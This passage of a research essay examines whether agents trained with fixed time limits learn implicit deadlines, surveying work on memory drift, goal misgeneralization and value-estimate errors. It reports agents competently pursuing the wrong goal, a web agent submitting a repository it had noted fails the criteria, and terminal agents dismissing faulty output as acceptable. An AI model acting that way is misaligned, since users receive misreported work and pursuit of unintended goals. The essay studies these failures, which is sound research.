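The Sokoban agent also ran slightly past its training time limit in one test. Its training episodes lasted between 91 and 120 steps, with the limit chosen at random. Taufeeque and colleagues later replaced the network's final layers with simple readouts so that it could play on larger grids. It solved one of these larger levels only when they gave it 128 thinking steps first, by which time its memory had been running for longer than any training episode. If the network had contained a deadline based on an internal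 step count, it might have appeared here. This is only one level, though, and on another the agent succeeded with up to 16 thinking steps and failed with 32 or more, so extra time can also do harm.

### Circling when nothing is left to gain

On rare levels, the Sokoban agent got stuck for reasons unrelated to thinking time. In one, it pushed a box onto a target, pushed it off to make room for a second box, and then swapped them back, indefinitely. Placing a box earns a point and removing one loses a point, so each swap gains nothing, and every step loses 0.1. This is a planning failure that the agent's memory didn't prevent. A probe for whether the agent was in a cycle did only slightly better than always answering yes, which suggests that the network doesn't keep track of this.

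The same agent also walked in cycles until the time limit when it recognized that it had made a level unsolvable. Taufeeque and colleagues left these cycles out of their analysis because the number of cycles would have depended mostly on how long the limit was.

Once a push had ruined a level by making it unsolvable, the agent was in much the same position as one whose goal has expired. It could not stand still, every move lost it 0.1 points, and no route was better than any other as long as it left the placed boxes alone. It circled, so an agent past a deadline might circle too. But an agent on a ruined level would also circle in a longer run without any deadline. An experimenter would have to check whether the puzzle could still be solved, and whether the circling began at the time limit or after the push that ruined the level.

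## Loss of competence in unfamiliar states

A good training score shows that an agent can handle the situations that arise within T steps. The agent may be unable to handle situations that arise only later, and it may then stop collecting coins whatever the scope of its goal.

Some of these new situations arise in the environment. For example, the agents in Monster Gridworld cleared their grid of monsters, and a robot that walks for twice as long as usual may reach ground it has never crossed. The coin grid is an exception because the same situations keep recurring there.

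An agent's memory can enter unfamiliar states even when its environment remains familiar. For example, a recurrent agent trained to collect coins in 200-step episodes starts each episode with an empty memory and updates it at every step. By step 1,000 of a test, it has updated its memory 1,000 times without a reset, and the contents may be unlike anything the policy had to act on in training.

Small errors can also accumulate. Suppose a robot walks down a corridor with a wall 3 meters away on either side and drifts 1 centimeter to the left with each step. In 200-step episodes it never gets more than 2 meters off course, so the drift does no harm. Without a reset at step 200, it hits the wall at step 300. Prediction errors can accumulate too. One of the agents in *Tape*, the cellular-automaton benchmark, learns to predict the results of its actions, then bases further predictions on those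 predictions. Its error had grown about fourfold by 16 steps ahead.

If the robot drifted 2 centimeters per step, it would hit the wall at step 150, while still within the training time limit, so training would probably correct the drift. But training can't correct a flaw that does no harm until after step 200. We should therefore expect more competence failures after the time limit than before it, which is also when a deadline in the robot's goal would affect its behavior.

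### Wrong goal or lost ability

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal, from capability generalization failure, or competence failure. The paper demonstrates goal misgeneralization with agents trained on a version of the platform game CoinRun in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it, the agents still got past enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

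Shah and colleagues describe an agent that can fail by losing its competence or by competently pursuing the wrong goal. It had learned to visit colored spheres in the correct order by following an expert partner. When the experimenters turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they gave it a partner that always visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that partner skillfully and lost more and more points. It did worse than an agent that did nothing, which would usually have scored 0 or 1.

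Langosco and colleagues also turned the distinction into a calculation, based on Orseau and colleagues' comparison of "agents" and "devices". A policy has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward but its path is more probable for an agent pursuing some goal than for a device following fixed responses. In a small maze, a policy that went to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, while one that had memorized a single route, and got stuck when it started somewhere else, had a probability of 0.07. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

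This kind of test works best when an agent keeps doing something purposeful past the limit, as the shield collectors did, and is less useful when the agent stops. An agent whose goal has expired may wander at random, and the calculation will then classify it as a device, just like an agent that has lost its skills. Shah and colleagues' criteria for their own examples have the same limitation, because a model must visibly keep its capabilities and do nearly as well as possible at some non-trivial task, and an idle agent does neither.

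An agent could stop exactly at step T without having any goal. Langosco and colleagues point out that agents tend to memorize simple sequences of actions if their training isn't varied enough. An agent that had memorized T actions would run out of them at step T.

### Testing for a hidden ability

Shah and colleagues also define capability in a way that doesn't depend on what an agent visibly does. A model is capable of a task in some setting if tuning it to do the task well there is quick compared with learning the task from scratch. Suppose a coin collector stops at step 200. If a little extra training on later steps soon had it collecting coins at its usual rate, it would count as having been capable all along.

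Shah and colleagues call this definition provisional. One of their examples is a program that books flights by weighting cost, number of stops and whether the flight is at night. They take quick tuning here to mean changing the three weights directly. Under this definition, the program is capable of choosing the most expensive flight, but not of choosing by a feature it has no weight for. They call the question of what quick tuning can achieve "thorny" even in this simple case, and a neural network has no labeled weights to adjust.

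For overruns, the bigger difficulty is that extra training can create the ability it is supposed to detect. It can also change the agent's goal, because it rewards coins collected after step 200. The agent would start collecting again whether the training had repaired a broken skill or removed a deadline from its goal. The experimenter would have to distinguish the two by how much training it took, and research on language models shows that very little training may repair even a severe breakdown.

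### Memory states that training never reached

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, studied language models that read text one token at a time and keep a running summary of it, called the state. Mamba-2 is one of these models. In simplified form, it does two calculations at each token:

new state = A × old state + B × token

output = C × new state

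The model uses the output to predict the next token. Because the state has a fixed size, such a model could in principle read a text of any length, but its predictions often become much worse on texts longer than those it trained on.

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu explain this with the unexplored states hypothesis. Training on short texts exposes a recurrent model to only some of the states it would pass through if it kept running indefinitely. With enough training, the model overfits to the states it has reached and does badly when a longer text takes it into others.

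In a Mamba-2 model with 130 million parameters, trained on texts of 2,048 tokens, the spread of the values in the state almost doubled between positions 2,048 and 8,192. Only a minority of the network's parts changed this way. The problem is that the values keep changing past the training length, not that they are large, since the repaired models described below had larger values at almost every position.

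Buitrago Ruiz and Gu compared each model's predictions from a whole text with its predictions from only the recent part. In the models that failed, the earliest tokens still strongly influenced predictions thousands of positions later, when they should hardly have mattered, so these models had not forgotten too much.

The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from a method called state passing. A model normally starts each training text with an empty state. With state passing, it usually starts with the state left over from a different text, so it trains on later states without needing longer texts. After 500 steps of this extra training, about 0.1% of the original training budget, models that had trained on about 2,000 tokens could handle texts of 128,000 tokens. For 32,000 tokens, 100 steps were enough.

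Random starting states worked less well. Starting from pure noise slightly helped a model with 370 million parameters but not models with 780 million or 1.3 billion. Noise with the same average and spread as real final states greatly improved the two smaller models, but the largest still failed. Practice with unfamiliar states apparently helps only if they resemble the states a long text produces.

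These results show that quick tuning can be misleading. By Shah and colleagues' definition, the models could handle long texts all along, because a tiny amount of tuning was enough. But before the tuning, they predicted those texts badly because they couldn't use their memory properly. An agent that recovers after a little extra training may have had the same problem.

### A breakdown that looks like a deadline

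The timing of the failure can also make it look like a learned deadline. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu trained models from scratch on texts of various lengths. When the texts were too short for the size of the model, its predictions deteriorated soon after the length it had trained on, whatever that length was. An expired goal wouldn't explain this, since the models were only predicting text. If coin collectors were trained with limits of 100, 200 and 400 steps, memory failure could likewise make each one stop soon after its own limit, even if none had learned a deadline.

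Comparing early and late stages of training wouldn't help much either. One 85-million-parameter Mamba-2 model began to fail on longer texts only after it had trained on at least 7.5 times as much text as a standard formula recommends for its size. Similarly, a recurrent agent might continue past step T early in its training but stop there later. The agent could then seem to have gradually acquired a deadline, when it had only become too specialized in the memory states of short episodes.

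The general argument applies to any agent whose memory starts empty and never runs past step T in training, but the details may not carry over. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu tested four recurrent designs, but not the LSTM, which many of the agents in timing and planning experiments use. They also measured predictions on real text, where a bad prediction doesn't affect what the model reads next. An agent's bad move does affect what it sees next, so its memory and its surroundings could become unfamiliar together.

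However, agents often still perform well when their memory runs for longer than it did in training. To save computation, developers commonly train recurrent policies on short segments of experience, then let the memory run for a whole episode in tests. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) calls the resulting mismatch inevitable but says it doesn't tend to harm performance much.

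### Agents whose memory runs for longer

In *Memo*, Gupta, Yadav and colleagues (2025) ran agents for about eight times as long as in training. The agents searched simulated homes for one object after another, and their memory of earlier searches lasted up to 4,096 steps in training and 32,000 in tests. One agent kept its full history, while another, called Memo, periodically condensed its history into a few summary tokens.

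Both agents kept improving until about step 10,000, roughly 2.5 times the training length, and then got worse. Gupta and colleagues attribute the decline to the agents' limited ability to handle longer histories. The improvement after step 4,096, the training length, is evidence against a deadline there. The later decline could in theory reflect a deadline at step 10,000, but nothing in the training singled out that step. The agent with the full history also lost more of its success rate than Memo did, which a difference in memory explains more naturally than a difference in goals.

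*Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compares memory designs more closely. In one of its tasks, an agent searches a dark room for a hidden key and then a hidden door. It makes repeated attempts in the same room, so it does better if it remembers where the key and door are. The agents trained on tasks lasting 500 steps and were then tested on tasks lasting 4,000, with their policies frozen.

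Their own design keeps at most the latest 32 steps in full, along with a fixed-size summary. Whenever the 32 places are full, the agent rewrites the summary and clears those places, which happens about 15 times in a training task and about 124 times in a long test. The agent was competitive with the others at 500 steps and, despite the extra rewrites, still performed well at the end of 4,000, while agents with ever-growing memories deteriorated.

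All the agents had the same reward, learning algorithm and amount of training, so memory is the most likely cause of the difference. Further tests showed that the agent relied on its summary. When Wang and colleagues cleared the summary, the benefit disappeared, and when they replaced it with one from another task, the agent's behavior shifted towards that task.

Still, the comparison doesn't completely rule out a learned deadline in the agents that deteriorated. A transformer with a full history typically numbers its observations continuously, which gives it a rough clock but also means that it never saw numbers above 500 in training. The agent with the fixed summary numbers its observations from 1 to 32 and then starts again. A long run is less likely to confuse it, but it also has less information to learn a deadline from.

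Overwriting the summary may help because it prevents the kind of drift found in Mamba-2. Wang and colleagues prove that the values in an overwritten summary stay within a fixed range however long the run lasts. If the agent instead adds each update to the old summary, the guaranteed range widens with every update. This version was also less stable in their tests. *PAR* (2026) applies a similar remedy to looped models, which pass their data through the same layers repeatedly. It identifies drift in the state as one of two reasons these models fail on longer problems, and keeps the state at its original scale on every pass.

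### Twice as many steps in *Tape*

The agents in *Tape* trained with a limit of 32 steps and did slightly worse with a limit of 64. Each agent sees a row of 32 cells, each containing a 0 or a 1. On every step the agent flips one cell, and then a hidden rule updates the whole row. The agent succeeds if every cell becomes 0. The table shows how often the agents succeeded with each limit, under rules from their training and under new ones.

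| Agent | Training rules, 32 steps | Training rules, 64 steps | New rules, 32 steps | New rules, 64 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 7.3% | 7.0% | 4.8% | 4.1% |
| DQN with contrastive learning | 8.0% | 7.6% | 5.6% | 4.8% |
| DQN with altered observations | 8.2% | 7.8% | 5.6% | 4.8% |
| DQN that infers the rule | 7.4% | 7.0% | 4.8% | 4.1% |
| DreamerV3-style world model | 6.2% | 5.9% | 3.6% | 3.1% |
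| PPO | 7.0% | 6.7% | 4.2% | 3.6% |
| PPO with domain randomization | 6.9% | 6.5% | 4.0% | 3.4% |

The paper describes the drop at 64 steps as 10 to 20%. That range is right for the new rules, under which every agent lost about 14 or 15% of its successes, but under the training rules the agents lost only 4 to 6%.

The drop in success rate is strange because an episode ends as soon as the agent succeeds. An agent that behaved as usual for the first 32 steps would keep all its successes and could only add to them in the next 32. All seven agents did worse under both sets of rules, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. They probably behaved differently during the first 32 steps.

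The agents' clock may explain the drop. Each agent receives the current step divided by the time limit as its clock reading. If the limit in this calculation also doubled, the clock would have read 0.25 at step 16 instead of the usual 0.5. The agents would then have been acting on the wrong time during steps they had practiced, and the overrun wouldn't have caused the drop.

The low success rates make these results weak evidence about goals, but they are partly due to the difficulty of the task. Even a planner that knew the hidden rule succeeded only 18.7% of the time within its compute budget. The paper also reports the row's final distance from all zeros, which might have revealed partial progress. But this figure equals 1 minus the success rate in every case, which is inconsistent with the near misses the paper reports elsewhere.

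### Goals that are farther away

A longer run can also give an agent time to pursue goals that were out of reach in training. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Myers, Ji and Eysenbach, 2025) examines when a policy that has learned to reach nearby goals will also reach distant ones, an ability called horizon generalization. The paper connects this ability with planning invariance, which means that a policy takes the same action whether its target is a distant goal or a waypoint on the best route there.

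Suppose a planning-invariant policy always takes the shortest route to any goal up to 10 steps away. When a goal is 20 steps away, the policy acts as it would if it were heading for a waypoint halfway there. It knows how to reach the waypoint, and from there the goal is only 10 steps away. The policy can therefore reach goals 20 steps away, and by the same reasoning 40, 80 and so on. But it must already be good at short trips everywhere. A policy that moves at random is perfectly planning-invariant, because it ignores its target, but it is still bad at reaching goals.

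Real policies lose some of their success each time the distance doubles. Myers and colleagues model this by supposing that a policy always succeeds up to some distance, and that every doubling multiplies its success rate by a factor η. They then define its reach as the area under the graph of success against distance, with the initial distance as the unit. In the worst case, this gives

reach = 1 + η(2 − 1) + η²(4 − 2) + η³(8 − 4) + …

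= 1 + η(1 + 2η + 4η² + …)

= 1 + η/(1 − 2η).

The last step works only if η is below 0.5, because otherwise the sum grows without limit. With η at 0.1, the reach is 1 + 0.1/0.8 = 1.125, barely more than the reach of a policy that can't go beyond its initial distance.

| η | Reach | Success at 8 times the initial distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.125 | 0.1% |
| 0.4 | 3 | 6.4% |
| 0.5 | Infinite | 12.5% |
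| 0.8 | Infinite | 51.2% |

Even with an infinite reach, a policy whose η is 0.5 misses seven out of eight goals at eight times the initial distance.

In a simple navigation task, Myers and colleagues found an η of about 0.5 for several methods that represent distances as straight lines between learned points. A method based on the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour can't be shorter than the direct route, reached about 0.8. They also trained a simulated four-legged robot on goals up to 10 meters away. Some methods worked much better than others on more distant goals, but none generalized perfectly.

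"Horizon" here means the distance from start to goal, not the time since the reset. On the ten-by-ten coin grid, a coin is never more than 18 moves away, even at step 10,000, so an agent doesn't need horizon generalization to keep collecting coins.

Loss of competence matters when the purpose of the overrun is to let the agent reach something far away. Suppose an agent always reaches goals up to 200 steps away, has an η of 0.5, and gets 800 steps to reach a goal 800 steps away. It will succeed only about a quarter of the time, even if its goal has no deadline. Because distance causes these failures, the agent may go wrong from the first step, but it should still be able to reach a nearby goal after step 200.

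## Wrong value estimates past the limit

An agent can also stop collecting coins because its predictions of reward are wrong. Its value estimate comes from a network trained only on steps up to T, so it may be far off at later steps. This error can affect the agent's behavior only if the agent uses the estimate to choose its actions.

### Which agents act on their predictions

A Q-learning agent learns a value estimate, called a Q-value, for each available action and takes the action with the highest Q-value. An error in these estimates after step T can change the agent's next action.

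Some planners also use a value estimate during the run. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, describe how one of them, TD-MPC2, works. It simulates many short sequences of actions and gives each a score:

score = discounted reward over the next H steps + γᴴ × value estimate for the state at the end

The agent takes the first action of the best sequence and then plans again. Looking ahead makes it less dependent on accurate estimates than an agent that takes the highest-valued action, but the guaranteed reduction is only about 9% with a discount factor of 0.99 and ten-step plans. TD-MPC2's estimates were 15% too high when a simulated one-legged robot had to stand and 2,159% too high when a humanoid had to run. An error that raises every plan's score equally does no harm, because the ranking stays the same.

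PPO is an actor-critic algorithm: the policy is the actor and the value estimate is the critic. During training, the critic's predictions help determine whether an action turned out better or worse than expected, and the algorithm adjusts the actor accordingly. During a test, the actor chooses every action without using the critic, so deleting the critic at step 200 would not change the agent's behavior.

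*Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) reports that after training a language model with PPO, most people discard the value model and deploy only the policy. It proposes using the value model to guide a search over possible texts. Errors in the value model's predictions would then affect the text produced at run time.

The actor's behavior can conflict with the critic's value estimates. In one of their CoinRun tests, Langosco and colleagues let the agent walk through the wall at the end of the level. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. An agent acting on this estimate would have stayed at the wall or gone back to it, but this agent walked through all 114 times it reached the wall.

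We also can't infer much about what a policy can do from its critic's errors. *VinePPO* (2024) used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter language model on math problems, and for most of training the critic was barely better than chance at picking the best next step. Its predictions got worse as a solution went on, possibly because later steps resembled the training data less.

A wrong value estimate at step 250 does not affect what a PPO agent does in the overrun. Only the estimates used in training could have shaped its policy, and training included no steps after T. Partial-episode bootstrapping does, however, use the estimated value of the state at step T, which it counts as future reward. If that estimate was too high for some final states, training may have steered the policy towards them.

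### What agents learn to predict near the limit

The three treatments of the time limit lead to different predictions about the last steps of an episode. Pardo and colleagues' pole-balancing task, InvertedPendulum, is a convenient example because little changes during a good run except the time. The agent earns 1 point for each step it keeps the pole up, for up to 1,000 steps.

With a discount factor of 0.99 and n steps left, an agent that never drops the pole has a return of 100 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ). A time-aware agent can learn this return for every n. The standard agent doesn't observe n, and one step in 1,000 ends its episode, so its value estimate v settles at about 91, the solution of v = 1 + 0.999 × 0.99 × v. With partial-episode bootstrapping, the estimate is 100, the solution of v = 1 + 0.99v.

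| Steps left | Time-aware agent | Standard agent | Partial-episode bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 91 | 100 |
| 100 | 63 | 91 | 100 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 91 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | 91 | 100 |

The agents that Pardo and colleagues trained with PPO followed the first two patterns, though the standard agent took much longer to learn its estimate.

A falling estimate doesn't necessarily change what the agent should do. With 100 steps left, the time-aware agent's estimate has dropped by more than a third, but the agent should still keep the pole up. In an overrun, only the time-aware agent receives a clock reading it has never seen, while the other two agents make the same estimate at step 1,001 as at step 500 because a balanced pole looks the same to them.

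### A clock that runs below its range

There is no correct value to estimate for "minus 50 steps left". In *Temporal Difference Models*, Pong, Gu and colleagues (2018) trained Q-values to predict how close an agent could get to a goal in a given number of further steps, τ. At τ = 0, the agent receives a penalty equal to its distance from the goal, and the episode ends. For a larger τ, the algorithm computes the estimate from the one for τ − 1. If it started at τ = −1, the same rule would lead to −2, then −3, and never reach τ = 0, where the penalty applies.

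Designers usually keep the clock inside its range. In Liu and Jing's method, the countdown to a robot's next subgoal goes from H to 1 and then restarts at H. *Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) describes agents that receive a command such as "get 30 coins in 200 steps" instead of predicting reward. After each step, the software subtracts the reward earned and the time used from the command. In tests, it keeps the number of steps at 1 or more.

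This keeps the clock valid, but the command may still be unfamiliar to the agent. If a coin collector had 28 coins by step 200, it would start the overrun with a command to get two coins in one step, which is impossible on the grid.

If an experimenter lets the clock keep falling, the result depends on the network. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into 0. Just outside the training range, these networks' predictions became almost perfectly straight lines. Xu and colleagues proved this for very wide two-layer networks and also observed it in deeper ones.

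*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra et al., 2026) compared three types of unit by training small networks on y = x² for x between −3 and 3. Beyond that range, a ReLU network continues with its last slope, so at x = 6 it gives about 27 instead of 36. A network of sigmoid units, which flatten out for large inputs, leveled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. GELU units, common in language models, are flat on one side and rise on the other. The GELU network kept growing on both sides because it contained units facing in each direction.

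In networks with many inputs, predictions often move towards a constant instead as the inputs become less familiar. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found this in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, which tested image and text models on eight datasets. The constant was usually close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. For a value estimate, that would be roughly the average return in training. Rocha and colleagues think both patterns are real, and that predictions continue in a straight line when a network has few inputs and nothing inside it limits the size of its signals.

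A coin collector that receives a few coordinates and a clock might therefore extend its value estimates along a straight line, while one that sees the grid as an image might revert to an average value. The second prediction is uncertain because Kang and colleagues changed whole images and texts, and running past the time limit may change only one number in the agent's input.

Extrapolating value estimates linearly can make an agent fail past the limit. For example, suppose a Q-learning agent on the pole task has one action that drops the pole at once. With n steps left and no discounting, balancing is worth n points and dropping the pole is worth 1. If the network extrapolates both values linearly, then at −50 steps left it predicts −50 for balancing and still 1 for dropping. The agent would drop the pole to avoid losing points, although no step in this task has ever cost it a point. An observer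 would see the pole fall suddenly just after the training time limit.

### Why the errors tend to be optimistic

Random errors turn into a bias when an agent always takes the highest estimate. Suppose four moves are all worth 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 9 or 11. The highest estimate is 11 unless all four are too low, which happens one time in 16. On average, the agent expects 10.875 and gets 10.

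The problem is worst in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from recorded experience and can't try actions itself. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) trained pairs of agents on Hopper with the same algorithm and data. One agent collected the data while the other only learned from it. The second agent did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. In another test, an agent trained on a million steps of expert behavior soon began to take actions the expert hadn't taken, because it overestimated their value.

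The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains how such errors spread. Each Q-learning update uses the highest-valued action in the next state, and that action may not be in the data. If its estimated value is too high, bootstrapping passes the error back to earlier states.

*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) attributes much of the overestimation to ReLU networks extrapolating in straight lines outside their data. In one set of Hopper recordings, the average action was 62% of the largest possible size, but the actions with the highest value estimates averaged 95%. Layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, only reduced this to 94%.

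Value estimates can also be too low. In *Dream-MPC* (2026), a version of TD-MPC2 trained without its planner had to predict the returns of a much stronger policy. It underestimated them and gave nearly the same estimate for every episode.

An agent that is still learning can correct an overestimate by trying the action, getting less than it predicted, and lowering the estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that an agent learning from a fixed set of data can't do this, and neither can a frozen agent in an overrun. The comparison isn't exact, because in an overrun the situation is usually unfamiliar, not just the action. Learning has also stopped, so an error can't spread any further.

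Training may also leave some errors uncorrected. In a toy example from Lin, Wang and colleagues, a planner that starts on the left always finds the best reward, so it never visits another end state that it overvalues. When a run starts on the right, this error leads the planner to the worse outcome.

### How one inflated estimate can stop an agent

A small error in its value estimates can make an agent idle. Suppose the coin collector is a Q-learning agent that can also wait for a step, and it correctly predicts a return of 14 if it heads for the next coin. Waiting delays every later coin by one step, so it is worth 0.99 × 14 = 13.86. If unfamiliar clock readings after step 200 raise the estimate for waiting by 2% and leave the estimate for heading to the coin unchanged, waiting is now valued at about 14.14, and an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will wait.

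| | Head for the coin | Wait | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to step 200 | 14.00 | 13.86 | Head for the coin |
| After step 200 | 14.00 | 14.14 | Wait |

Waiting doesn't move the agent or the coin, so the agent keeps waiting as long as the error lasts. On every step it predicts a return of about 14 and collects nothing.

The agent has stopped because it expects waiting to bring more reward than moving. A coin is still worth 1, as it was in training, and the agent still takes the action with the highest predicted return. An agent whose goal expired at step 200 would behave the same way, but it would have no preference for waiting over moving.

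Training would soon have fixed this. Waiting earns nothing and leads back to the same square, so the target for the estimate would be 0.99 × 14.14, which is just under 14. Once the estimate reached that target, the agent would start moving again. A PPO agent whose critic had the same fault would never have stopped, because its actor doesn't use the critic to choose actions.

The more a choice affects the return, the larger the error in the value estimates must be to reverse it. Waiting for one step reduces the coin collector's predicted return by only 1%, while an action that ended the run would reduce it to zero. If estimates get gradually worse after step T, idling and small detours should therefore appear before serious mistakes. But many people would also expect an agent with a deadline to idle, so idling alone would not show that the estimates are wrong.

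### What a prediction of zero means

A deadline in an agent's value estimate isn't enough to show that its goals have one, so its behavior is still needed as evidence. If the estimate falls to 0 at step T, the agent predicts no more reward, but it may still care about what happens later. Similarly, someone whose contract ends on Friday expects no wages on Saturday but may want money as much as ever.

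The value of the future is the sum of all expected outcomes, each multiplied by the weight used earlier to describe goal scope. The total is 0 if the agent gives later outcomes no weight, and also if it gives them full weight but expects nothing to happen. Training to a fixed limit can't distinguish these cases, because no reward arrives after T. When an algorithm treats a timeout as a termination, Pardo and colleagues describe the timeout as entry into a state that gives zero reward forever. That description fits the second case, because it is about what will happen after T and not about how much it matters.

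The difference can show up in behavior. Suppose an experimenter holds a time-aware coin collector's clock at "one step left" throughout the overrun. The correct Q-value is then 1 for a move onto a neighboring coin and 0 for every other move. On most squares the agent predicts no reward from any move, so small errors in its estimates determine where it goes. When it is next to a coin, it takes the coin. It would collect few coins overall, though it would still prefer a coin to no coin.

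This distinction is limited because a Q-learning agent's choices depend only on its Q-values, which don't separate how much it expects from how much it cares. If those values were 0 everywhere, even next to a coin, the agent would act as if outcomes no longer mattered. That would count as an implicit deadline even if the cause was a false prediction that coins had become worthless, because the definition concerns how an agent acts.

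In a PPO agent, a fall to 0 is even weaker evidence, because the critic that makes the prediction doesn't choose the actions. A steady estimate doesn't show that the goal is timeless, either. The standard pole balancer would still predict about 91 points at step 1,001, but it has no clock, so it would do that whatever its goal was.

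## Language-model agents given more steps than in training

A language-model agent acts by writing text. It reads its task and the record of the run so far, then writes a command, such as a click on a web page or a line of code. Software carries out the command and adds the result to the record. Each exchange is called a turn, or step.

Unlike the coin collector, most of these agents can end a run by submitting an answer. This is a termination, whereas running out of steps is a timeout. An agent that answers early never runs past its training time limit, so more of the evidence is about when agents stop than about what they do late in a long run.

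### Turns, tokens and hours

Trainers can cap a run by turns, tokens or time. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model to work in a computer terminal by typing commands. Each run had a one-hour limit and could take more than 300 turns.

The training software also imposed a less obvious limit. It started 560 runs for each batch of 512 and cancelled the rest once 512 had finished. At one point it cancelled 48 of 561 runs. Slow runs were therefore less likely to affect training, even when they stayed within the one-hour limit. An experimenter who took the official limit as T would overestimate how much experience the agent had with the later part of a run.

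The context window also limits how long an agent can run. Once a run fills the window, it can continue only if the software removes some of the earlier text. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, offers tools that delete old command results and keep important findings in a separate memory. After that, the agent works from an edited record, so its input changes along with the step count.

Trainers can also state a limit in the prompt. An agent that stops at that limit may just be following an instruction, so a test for an implicit deadline should leave the limit out. The agent may still be able to count its turns from the record.

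### Web agents trained with few steps

Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) ran a test close to this in *Thinking vs. Doing*. They trained Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model, to carry out tasks on copies of websites such as a shop and a discussion forum. Separate agents had limits of 5, 10 and 20 steps during training. In each round, the researchers kept only the successful runs and trained the model to make the actions in them more likely. They then tested the agents on 62 other tasks with a limit of 30 steps, though most tasks of this kind take about six.

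The 5-step agent learned quickly, but its success rate fell as training continued. In the test it often ended its runs too early, although it had many more steps available. The 20-step agent learned more slowly. At first it picked up habits such as going back or trying random links, and it became more reliable only after several rounds. It did better than the others on complicated sites. On simple sites, the step limit made little difference.

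Shen and colleagues also trained agents on many more tasks, with a limit of 10 steps, a limit of 30 steps, or a limit that rose from 10 to 30 during training. The table shows the agents' success rates on two benchmarks.

| Training limit | WebVoyager | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| 10 steps | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| 30 steps | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| Rising from 10 to 30 | 64.8% | 26.1% |

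A longer step limit didn't help by itself. The 30-step agent drifted into aimless exploration and did worse on WebVoyager than the model it started from.

### A deadline, a habit or a missing skill

The 5-step agent could in principle have learned a deadline. Its prompt didn't mention the limit, but it listed all the agent's past actions, so the agent could count them. The agent also had a reason to answer by step 5. Suppose an answer now has a 20% chance of being right, and three more steps would raise this to 60%. If the run is about to end, the agent should guess now. An agent that had learned to guess at step 5 might still guess then in a 30-step test, much as the hopping robot dived at its usual limit.

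A habit of finishing would also explain the early stops. The 10-step agent's runs kept getting shorter during training, although its limit stayed the same. The limit gave the agent no reason to keep finishing sooner, since a correct answer earned the same reward at any step. But keeping only successful runs can shorten an agent's runs over time if short attempts succeed more often. Suppose half of an agent's attempts are short and succeed 60% of the time, and half are long and succeed 30% of the time. Two-thirds of the successes are then short. If the agent copies that mix, short runs make up 80% of the successes in the next round and 89% in the one after.

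One case looks very much like a habit. An agent trained with the rising limit had to find a GitHub repository from 2022. It found one from 2021, wrote that this didn't meet the criteria, and submitted it anyway.

The 5-step agent may also have lacked the skills for a longer run. It never trained on a successful run of more than five steps, so it had little chance to learn how to recover from a mistake. Early in training, the agent with the rising limit tended to keep retrying the first recipe it found when looking for one with enough reviews. It learned to go back and try others only after the limit had risen. Shen and colleagues think that short limits do harm mainly because they leave fewer and shorter successful runs to learn from.

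The model sometimes stopped too early even before it was trained with a time limit. When the untrained model submitted an answer, Shen and colleagues asked it to look at the page and think again. It changed its action about a quarter of the time, and its success rate rose from 23.8% to 26.1%, so it was evidently still able to make progress. But the request was a new instruction, so the result doesn't show that the model would have continued in pursuit of its original goal. Asking repeatedly also led it to replace some correct answers with wrong ones.

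Habit and lack of skill seem to explain the early stops better than a deadline does. Unlike a deadline, they account for why the runs got shorter and why backtracking appeared late. A deadline at step 5 could still have contributed, and an average run length isn't enough to rule it out.

### Terminal agents that learned by imitation

In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model without reward, by having it imitate 59,407 completed runs by a stronger model. They trained four versions, each on the same runs cut off after about 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens. They then gave each version eight attempts at every task in a terminal benchmark.

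| | 4K tokens | 8K tokens | 12K tokens | 16K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 24 | 25 | 29 | 26 |
| Successes without a command error | 17 | 25 | 29 | 27 |
| Successes after a command error | 61 | 72 | 82 | 83 |

Dang and colleagues conclude that the 4K student gives up too early and the 16K student continues too long, which they call over-persistence. On a web-scraping task, the 4K student never recovered after seeing the main bug. It dismissed the faulty output as acceptable, corrected the wrong file, or spent its remaining effort on another error. The 16K student often wrote a working program, noticed a small formatting problem, and then broke the program or got stuck trying to fix it.

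In this training, the student learned only to predict the teacher's next token, with no return to maximize and no value estimate, so a reward deadline can't have caused either pattern. The cut-offs did change which endings the student saw. In the 4K version, a run included its ending only if the teacher had finished within 4,000 tokens, so the student saw completed work only in short runs and never saw the teacher repair a mistake late in a long one.

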